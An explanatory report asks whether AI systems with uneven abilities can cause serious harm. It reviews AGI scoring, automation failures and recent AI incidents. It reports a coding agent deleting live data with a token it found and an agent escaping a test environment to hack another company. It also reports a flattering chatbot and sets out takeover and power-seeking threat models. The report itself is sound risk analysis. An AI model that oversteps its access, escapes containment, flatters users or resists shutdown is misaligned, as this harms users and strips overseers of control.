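# Can AI systems with only some human abilities cause serious harm?

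## What does it mean for an AI to have only some human abilities?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not gain human abilities all at once, or in the order that children do. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it, and the best ones now also handle images, sound and software. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave one such model, OpenAI's GPT-5, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call a mix of abilities above and below the human level "jagged", or uneven.

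Much of the debate about AI danger concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches a well-educated adult across all the main mental abilities. If serious danger begins only with AGI, governments and companies can treat systems with only some of these abilities as ordinary products and save the heavier precautions for later. But safety rules that take effect only at AGI would come too late if these less complete systems can do grave harm.

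### Ability, values and access

How dangerous a system is depends on its values and access as well as its abilities. Ability (or capability) means what a system can do on a given kind of task when it tries, or when someone asks it to. Values (or dispositions) are the goals it acts on or the behaviour it tends towards, whether or not it has feelings about them. Access covers the tools, accounts, money, data, machinery and decision rights it can use.

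The example of a bookkeeper at a small firm shows the difference between abilities, values and access. Knowing how to move money out of the firm's bank account is an ability. Honesty and a habit of skipping checks both count as values. The right to sign for payments is access. A skilled, dishonest bookkeeper cannot empty the account alone without signing rights. An honest one who has those rights can still lose much of the money through bad arithmetic.

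Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, either directly or through other people's decisions. The indirect kind is called influence, such as a bookkeeper's ability to talk the owner into signing a document.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, draws a similar line. It tests what a system can do and leaves its "propensities", such as how willing it is to take risks, for separate study. It separates ability from access less sharply. It recommends that evaluators test a whole system along with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. It concedes that this has an odd result, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

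This report also distinguishes three levels of harm. Serious harm means deaths, major injury or large losses to many people, from which society recovers. Catastrophic harm means serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths as a working threshold. Existential harm means human extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The bookkeeper's empty account falls below all three. A software failure that wiped out the savings of a million households would be serious, and a pandemic that killed twenty million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

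### Ten abilities, scored

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below that, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

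The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. It adapts the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. It leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
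| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to understanding long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve, including planning and working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention, as text, sound or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
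| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, creating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some of GPT-5's middling scores combine points for some skills with zeros for others. All four of its points for retrieval were for fluency, and it got none for avoiding "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce with apparent confidence. A companion essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in a test of very specific facts. GPT-5's three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, and it scored zero on reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

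A low mark can also point to the wrong weakness. GPT-5 lost reasoning points partly on visual puzzles, which require finding the pattern in a set of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott note that on one such test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given written descriptions of the same puzzles, and then beat most people. The models could apparently reason well enough but had trouble seeing the shapes, so their low scores on the visual version didn't prove that they couldn't solve that kind of problem.

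The zero for memory storage has a simpler cause. Developers freeze a model like GPT-5 once training ends, so using it doesn't change it. It can work with the text it is given, including very long documents, but it starts each new session from the same state. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia". They warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they advise publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which would mean that an uneven system's weakest abilities limit what it can do overall.

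Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on its experience, so the two failures should not lower a score equally. His illustrative weights, based largely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Applied to the marks above, these weights nevertheless raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64%, because its strong areas count for more and the weight of memory storage falls from 10% to 7%. To detect the memory problem, Reynolds relies on a separate measure of whether a system still knows, after a delay and without outside help, what someone taught it.

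### What the models of late 2026 still lack

No newer scores on this scale seem to exist. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, relied on their table. Stanford HAI (2026) found that models take only months to master tests meant to stay hard for years. The table is therefore best read as a record of AI abilities as of 2025, and other tests are needed to show what has changed since.

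AI systems have improved most at reasoning about unfamiliar situations. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the part of the reasoning test in which a player must work out an unstated rule from feedback alone. A newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests a similar ability on a larger scale, using abstract games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes. With OpenAI's software for preserving its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call the model AGI because the games, unlike most real-world situations, have fixed rules and definite endings.

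Memory has improved too, though indirectly, through notes. The research group Epoch AI has models play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure and complicated board game, ten times in a row, and lets them keep notes between games. It counts how many of 21 objectives they achieve in the better of the last two games. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported little sign of learning. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported clearer gains. In one setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it had ten games than when it had two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score is now above the median of a small group of human players.

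These gains come from better notes and summaries. They are not evidence that the model itself retains anything, which is the ability scored as zero in the table. But if the system plays better by the tenth game, someone worried about harm may not care where the memory is kept.

AI systems still fall short of people most clearly in judgement on long, open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models in October averaged 65%. In a follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts, had trouble picking out the main finding and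 preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Mollick (2026) had a similar impression after using Fable 5.2 before its launch, calling it "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He thinks its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Such gaps can close quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic level.

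People disagree about whether any of this amounts to AGI. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, while Bauschard himself settled on "proto-AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that more test results may not settle the disagreement, because the leading definitions measure different things, such as performance on tasks, a human-style ability profile, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim that AGI had arrived held only under the performance definition.

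### Strange intelligence and savant systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the picture of intelligence as a ladder, which they think is a deeper problem than a badly defined term. In this picture, the bottom rung is narrow AI, which works in one domain, as a chess program does. AGI is level with humans, and superintelligence is above them, far exceeding people in practically every domain.

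They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence, so narrow and general AI differ by degree. But there are countless possible goals and environments, and a system that does well with some may do badly with others. Putting every mind on one scale requires deciding how to divide up the tasks and how much each should count, and no choice is clearly right. For any formula that gives a precise score, another that is about as reasonable gives a very different score. The shift in GPT-5's total from 57% to 64% is a mild example, because only the weights changed, not the list of ten abilities.

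Chilson and Schwitzgebel also see no reason to treat the human pattern of abilities as the standard. People learn languages easily, but they are poor at abstract logic, read slowly, and can keep only a few things in mind at once. They would do poorly on a test designed around the strengths of dolphins. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore call human-like thinking "familiar intelligence" and the AI kind "strange intelligence", which makes the comparison with humans explicit. Since AI systems have a different architecture and history from any animal, their strengths and failures should appear where people do not expect them.

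A silly mistake doesn't necessarily show that an AI lacks intelligence. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, for example, by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that these programs understand nothing. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. The mistakes reveal a blind spot, as optical illusions do in humans, and nobody treats those illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

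An excellent result also proves little about a system's other abilities. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. These tests are informative about people because a high score may go along with a wider set of skills, but that link may not hold for a machine that works differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that the abilities of AI models correlate strongly with the amount of computation used to train them. If many abilities rise together, a single number is a fair way to rank models against each other, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel probably understate how useful that is. But a single number does not help much in ranking models against people. Models can improve at everything and still be far ahead of humans in mathematics and behind them at spotting the main finding in a set of results. Even among leading models, the order depends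 on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at building software.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "savant" for systems that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. (They add that many autistic people object to the word when others apply it to humans.) *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2026) groups savant systems with superintelligence as "hyperintelligent" AI and contrasts both with AGI; its larger argument is about networks of such systems. On what Schneider calls the standard view, an AGI would be indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary mental tasks. According to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, she points out that a chatbot would have to get worse at many things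 to fit that description. People who expect a human-like AI to appear first, as a warning that superintelligence is near, may therefore be caught off guard. Development could skip that stage, so a safety rule tied to it might never take effect.

### "Below human level" as a guide to danger

A system counts as below human level if it does worse than people on at least one of the main abilities, or on some average of them. It can cause a particular harm if it is good enough at everything that harm requires. A system can therefore be below human level and still be able to cause the harm, just as a bookkeeper who can't drive or play chess can still steal from the firm. A weakness protects against a harm only if the harm requires the missing ability and nobody else supplies it.

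Hendrycks and colleagues accept this in their list of strategically important kinds of AI. They say some could arrive before AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens able to cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on systems such as power grids. Neither definition requires an ear for music or a fast reaction time, though both skills count towards the AGI score. A model can also get a top score on a test of one ability while lagging in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The same model averaged 65% on Epoch's office work.

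One reasonable argument for finding uneven systems reassuring is that causing a catastrophe might be a long and varied project that requires nearly every human ability, so a serious weakness in any of them would spoil it. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a marked weakness in any of their ten mental faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can manage. If mass harm always involved such tasks, a rating of "below human level" would be good news. The weak judgement that Hong found gives this argument some support for plans that an AI would have to run alone for months, but much less where a person directs the work and needs the system for one difficult step. An overall score can't show whether the argument holds for a particular kind of harm, so each kind has to be checked separately.

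An ability profile also does not measure an AI's values or access. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra would get the same scores even if one answered homework questions and the other had the administrator passwords for a hospital network.

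## What harm have systems with limited abilities already done?

Software far less capable than GPT-6 Astra has already done serious harm. Two of the best-documented cases, a trading program and a welfare debt scheme, were simple automation, not AI. They followed fixed rules and couldn't learn, plan or understand language, so the scale of the damage depended mostly on the access people had given them and how long people took to stop them. The cases from 2025 and 2026 involve much more capable AI systems, though they didn't always do more damage.

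### Knight Capital's trading software

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

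The program at fault was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight had stopped using one part of the router in 2003. That part had counted the shares already traded so that it would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program and didn't retest the old part. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned the old part on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran the old code, which kept sending orders because it no longer counted the shares traded. As a result, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

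The router could send orders extremely fast, but it couldn't detect when they were complete. Another part of Knight's system registered this but didn't pass it on. The router was connected directly to the exchanges, with the firm's own money at stake and no automatic limit to stop it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

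Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or shorten the episode. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that raised no alarms, didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They tried to fix it at one point by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old code as well. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode.

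The losses stopped growing when Knight stopped sending orders, and Knight bore most of them. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. Because the losses were concentrated in one firm, the episode is at most a borderline case of serious harm.

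### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt hurt far more people with an even simpler calculation. The Australian government introduced it in 2015 to recover money it believed it had overpaid to welfare recipients. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), in which Australia's financial regulator, APRA, summarizes the official inquiry, explains that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". It took a person's income over a long period from tax records and treated it as if they had earned it evenly.

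Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six months. Averaging their income over the year makes it look as though they earned A$1,000 every fortnight. They would then seem to have hidden income while on benefits, and to owe the government money, even if they had reported everything correctly.

The Robodebt scheme could compare a huge number of benefit records with tax data, but it couldn't tell when people had earned their money, and their entitlement depended on that. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme discusses automated decisions and data matching as features of the scheme. But a clerk doing the calculation by hand would have made the same mistake more slowly. The calculation was so harmful because it was connected to the state's power to demand and collect money. According to The New Daily (2023), the government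 wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

The inquiry also heard from the mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The mothers' evidence can't establish how much the notices contributed to each death. Even without the deaths, losses to so many people on low incomes count as serious harm.

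Ministers and officials could have stopped the scheme at any time, and many people told them to. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases. The inquiry heard that officials ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

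The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000, and accuses the previous government's ministers of dismissing or ignoring concerns for almost five years. The statement comes from a political rival, but the Commission was just as harsh, calling Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in a passage quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Unlike Knight's staff, who wanted to stop their software but didn't know how, the people in charge of Robodebt knew how to stop it and chose to keep it running.

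### AI agents that deleted data

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live customer data of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and was doing a routine job in a test version of the company's system. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The agent found one in an unrelated file and sent the delete command to Railway, which hosted the data. Crane says it took nine seconds to delete the volume, which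 held both the live data and its backups.

Unlike Knight's router, this agent had to be quite capable to cause the damage it did. It had to search files, recognise a token that would work and write a correct command. A weaker agent might have stayed stuck on the login problem. The agent that deleted the volume didn't check whether it belonged to the test version or the live one, or ask anyone first.

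That may have been a failure of values more than of ability. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane questioned it afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Crane calls this a confession, but it's weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it's true. The reply does suggest that the agent could have recognised the rule if it had checked.

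Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the agent's access. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway neither warned that it could also delete data nor offered a way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens did exist but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's token had the widest access available. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect at once.

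Nobody could have intervened in those nine seconds, so any protection had to be in place already. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than it seemed when Crane's post spread online. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

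A similar case from October 2026 is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a Swedish newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of a competition show. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the surviving raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both accounts could be partly right if someone gave an agent permission to delete files it didn't need to touch, but there is too little public evidence to tell.

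### An agent that broke into another company

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI, the agent used stolen login details and a previously unknown security flaw. It acted on its own, unlike the AI tools that criminals direct at a target.

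OpenAI's agent was clearly good at hacking, but the known damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several login credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the AI models it offers to the public, though it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools, and published its account five days before OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in with a more secure test environment, and Hugging Face's monitoring helped to limit the damage once the agent was out.

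California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. A court has yet to rule on these broader allegations, but OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in. The break-in shows that a system with enough skill at hacking can get more access than people give it.

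### Outages caused by rushed repairs

AI can also contribute to harm in organisations whose systems it never accesses. In November 2026, outages hit US banks and the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network for classified information. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a *Washington Sun* report that sources from Wall Street and the NSA told Congress that security updates were to blame. AI models had been finding serious security flaws, and organisations were rushing to fix them before attackers could use them. Some of the updates overwhelmed old systems. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, also reports that some of these fixes caused system failures.

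The models involved were very good at finding flaws, but people had to install the repairs safely. They could have moved more slowly, but that would have left known weaknesses open longer. The evidence is mostly second-hand, and it doesn't show that every outage that month had the same cause. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was "98 percent" sure that the problems were not a cyberattack.

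### Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot with no access to bank accounts or servers can still affect people through conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after a few days because it was too flattering and agreeable. Families of people who died by suicide have since sued the company over ChatGPT's part in the deaths. Boone reports that at least eight US states were also suing it by November 2026. The states claim that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia, and has coached people to kill themselves or to hurt or kill others.

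These allegations have not been proven. OpenAI responded to the states by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update confirms that the model was too flattering, but not that flattery led to anyone's death. Cause is hard to establish because people in distress may turn to a chatbot when they are already in danger, and a product with so many users will have some who die by suicide whatever it tells them. But a saved conversation can show whether the chatbot encouraged suicide or urged the person to get help.

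GPT-4o could produce fluent, sympathetic replies at any hour. The lawsuits suggest that ChatGPT handled users in danger badly, perhaps because it failed to recognise the danger or because it tended to please users anyway. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once, as it did in April 2025. Relatives and friends are less able to step in, because they may not know the conversations are happening. If the courts accept the claims about deaths, those deaths will be among the gravest harms described here, and the chatbot will have caused them with almost no technical access.

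### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's cars avoid crashes better than people do on average, but they have repeatedly driven into closed lanes. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because workers and equipment are present in construction zones. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

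Waymo already knew about the weakness. Similar incidents had happened in May, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over a software fault that could make them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving. Either the repair was incomplete or the November incidents had a different cause. California then barred Waymo from its freeways until it shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* counts as the second halt of 2026. Because the cars share software, a fault can appear in thousands of them at once, though the company can also decide to take them all off the freeway at once.

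Waymo's driverless cars have a good overall safety record. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes and on the researchers' judgement about which ones a person would have reported. It also varies between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo has since reached 271.3 million driverless miles, and *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, by the company's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

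Both these figures and the construction-zone failures matter, because a car can prevent many ordinary crashes and still be unusually dangerous to road workers. The IIHS data also come from before 2025, when Waymo expanded onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, so they are little evidence of how its cars handle freeway construction.

### How far the cases can be generalised

In these cases, the more capable systems did not consistently do more harm. Robodebt, which relied on basic arithmetic, did the most confirmed damage, while the agent that found an unknown security flaw and broke into Hugging Face did little publicly known damage. A system with very little intelligence can therefore do serious harm when it has wide access and people are slow to correct it. How quickly they need to act depends on the system. Forty-five minutes was far too slow for software that could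 make millions of trades in that time, but correcting Robodebt within a few months would have spared many of its victims.

But these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often automated systems cause harm. Nobody writes official reports on trading programs or database agents that work properly. Waymo is the only case here with good data on ordinary use, and its cars compare favourably with human drivers. The other cases don't show that people with the same access would have done better.

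People also made many of the decisions that led to harm. Knight's managers left the router without an automatic stop, and Australian officials ignored legal warnings. But the technology contributed to the harm as well as bad management. Without automation, Robodebt would probably have reached far fewer people before the courts ended it, and PocketOS lost its data only because an agent was skilled enough to find and use the token.

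None of these cases was close to catastrophic. In most of them, people could contain the damage by shutting something down and repair part of it with backups or refunds. A new pathogen, by contrast, would keep spreading after someone switched off the computer that helped design it. Nothing in the record so far shows that a system with limited abilities can cause that kind of harm, but accidents with trading software and databases are poor evidence that it can't.

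## Which abilities would be enough for mass harm?

An AI would need great skill in biology, but perhaps little else, to help someone create a dangerous pathogen. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, calls this kind of ability a "crucial capability", meaning one that could be enough for catastrophic harm without general superintelligence.

### Sotala's crucial capabilities

Many arguments about AI catastrophe have two steps: an AGI could become superintelligent, and a superintelligence could take over the world. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala points out that superintelligence matters in this argument only because it would include whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, and people watching for superintelligence could miss it.

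Sotala concentrates on three abilities that could do major damage: biological attack, cyberattack and social manipulation. He expects there are others. He also uses this focus on particular abilities to answer people who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence isn't a single quantity. An AI could be better than people at designing pathogens without ranking above them overall, even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody can rank all minds on one scale.

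Of these abilities, biological attack could most directly cause ten million deaths, because a pathogen can spread from person to person without further help. A cyberattack would kill people mainly through the things that computers control, such as hospital equipment and power grids. Manipulation would cause mass death only if the people it influenced had the means to kill on that scale, as some heads of government do.

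Sotala also sets a lower bar than world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give an AI complete control of the world. Sotala's "major strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to pose a risk of catastrophic harm. At ten million deaths, that harm would kill about one person in 800. To dominate the world, an AI would have to defeat every rival and stay in control. With only a major strategic advantage, it could still do enormous damage, even if it failed at whatever it was trying to achieve.

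An AI might attempt a takeover that it expected to lose. Sotala describes a world with several AI projects, in which each system calculates that another may act first. Because waiting would worsen its own chances, a system acts early, and its failed attempt could kill hundreds of millions of people. The disruption might then weaken the institutions needed to deal with the next dangerous AI, which is one way a catastrophic harm could become existential.

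Sotala was writing about AGIs that fall short of superintelligence, and his argument doesn't show that a narrower system could carry out a mass attack alone. But he points out that some enormous harms require no unusual ability. A person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had the authority to launch a nuclear power's weapons, and the danger in that case comes almost entirely from their access.

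### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that might seek power for their own ends. He sets three conditions for taking such a system seriously as a threat to humanity.

A system has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system engages in "agentic planning" if it pursues objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of how the world works. It has "strategic awareness" if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power over people.

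AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, meets the planning condition but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that prediction when planning. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chooses the plan to promote some objective of its own.

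Carlsmith doesn't require AGI because being better than people at a few powerful tasks might be enough. He deliberately sets the bar low and admits that some systems that meet it may not be very threatening, even as a group. He has never heard of a good ability threshold both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the power a skill brings can change dramatically as society and technology change.

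Carlsmith requires planning and awareness because an AI seeking power would work against the people trying to stop it after something goes wrong. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A system that doesn't seek power can still do a lot of harm, but people can contain it more easily because it won't resist. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Much of that estimate depends on why a system might seek power without being told to, which is a question about its values.

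In 2021 he thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That has partly changed. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face carried out a multi-step attack, and leading models can discuss what would happen if someone switched them off. It is much less clear how much they use that knowledge when they plan.

### Pandemic, cyberwarfare and self-sustaining AI

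Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI, two of the types of AI that Hendrycks and colleagues say could arrive before AGI, don't need goals of their own. They are defined by what they can do, whoever gives the orders. Pandemic AI must be able to both design and produce a pathogen, and production requires a laboratory and materials. A model that could only design one would need help from someone with access to them.

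Hendrycks and colleagues also list "Self-Sustaining AI", which could run indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence. This could make other harms much harder to stop. Knight Capital ended its losses by disconnecting its software, and Waymo can take its cars off the freeway, but a self-sustaining system might keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. It wouldn't necessarily be good at biology or hacking, so the harm might range from a nuisance to a catastrophe, depending on its other abilities.

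### When a person provides the plan and the motive

An AI that lacks planning, strategic awareness or a reason to do harm can get them from a person. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is very good at breaking into computers but never sets its own goals. The agency's officers choose the targets, decide when to attack and when to hide, and change the plan when the victims respond. The AI does the technical work. Together, the officers and the AI meet Carlsmith's three conditions, although the AI alone meets only one.

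Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, is a non-AI precedent. The worm had no aims and no understanding of international politics. Its makers, by most accounts the United States and Israel, supplied both through years of intelligence work and planning.

If people can fill these gaps, they and an AI together could be dangerous well before any AI is dangerous by itself. The AI may also not need to be as capable. Carlsmith requires a system that outperforms the best humans, partly because it would have to overcome human opposition. An AI that only raised amateurs to the level of an average professional would not meet his standard, but it could still increase the number of people able to mount a serious attack.

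This is partly the same problem that explosives, pathogens and nuclear weapons pose. They are also deadly in the wrong hands, and societies already have laws, police and export controls to deal with them. That is somewhat reassuring, because investigators can question suspects and trace their messages and purchases, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to find a hidden goal inside a model. A person can also direct only so many systems at once.

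Most tools, such as laboratory equipment, require a skilled user, and the shortage of skilled users limits how often people misuse them. AI could reduce that shortage by providing the skill itself. AI models are also unusually easy to copy. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare material and large facilities, while anyone with an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, can make another copy for almost nothing. The developer can't recall those copies if the model turns out to be dangerous.

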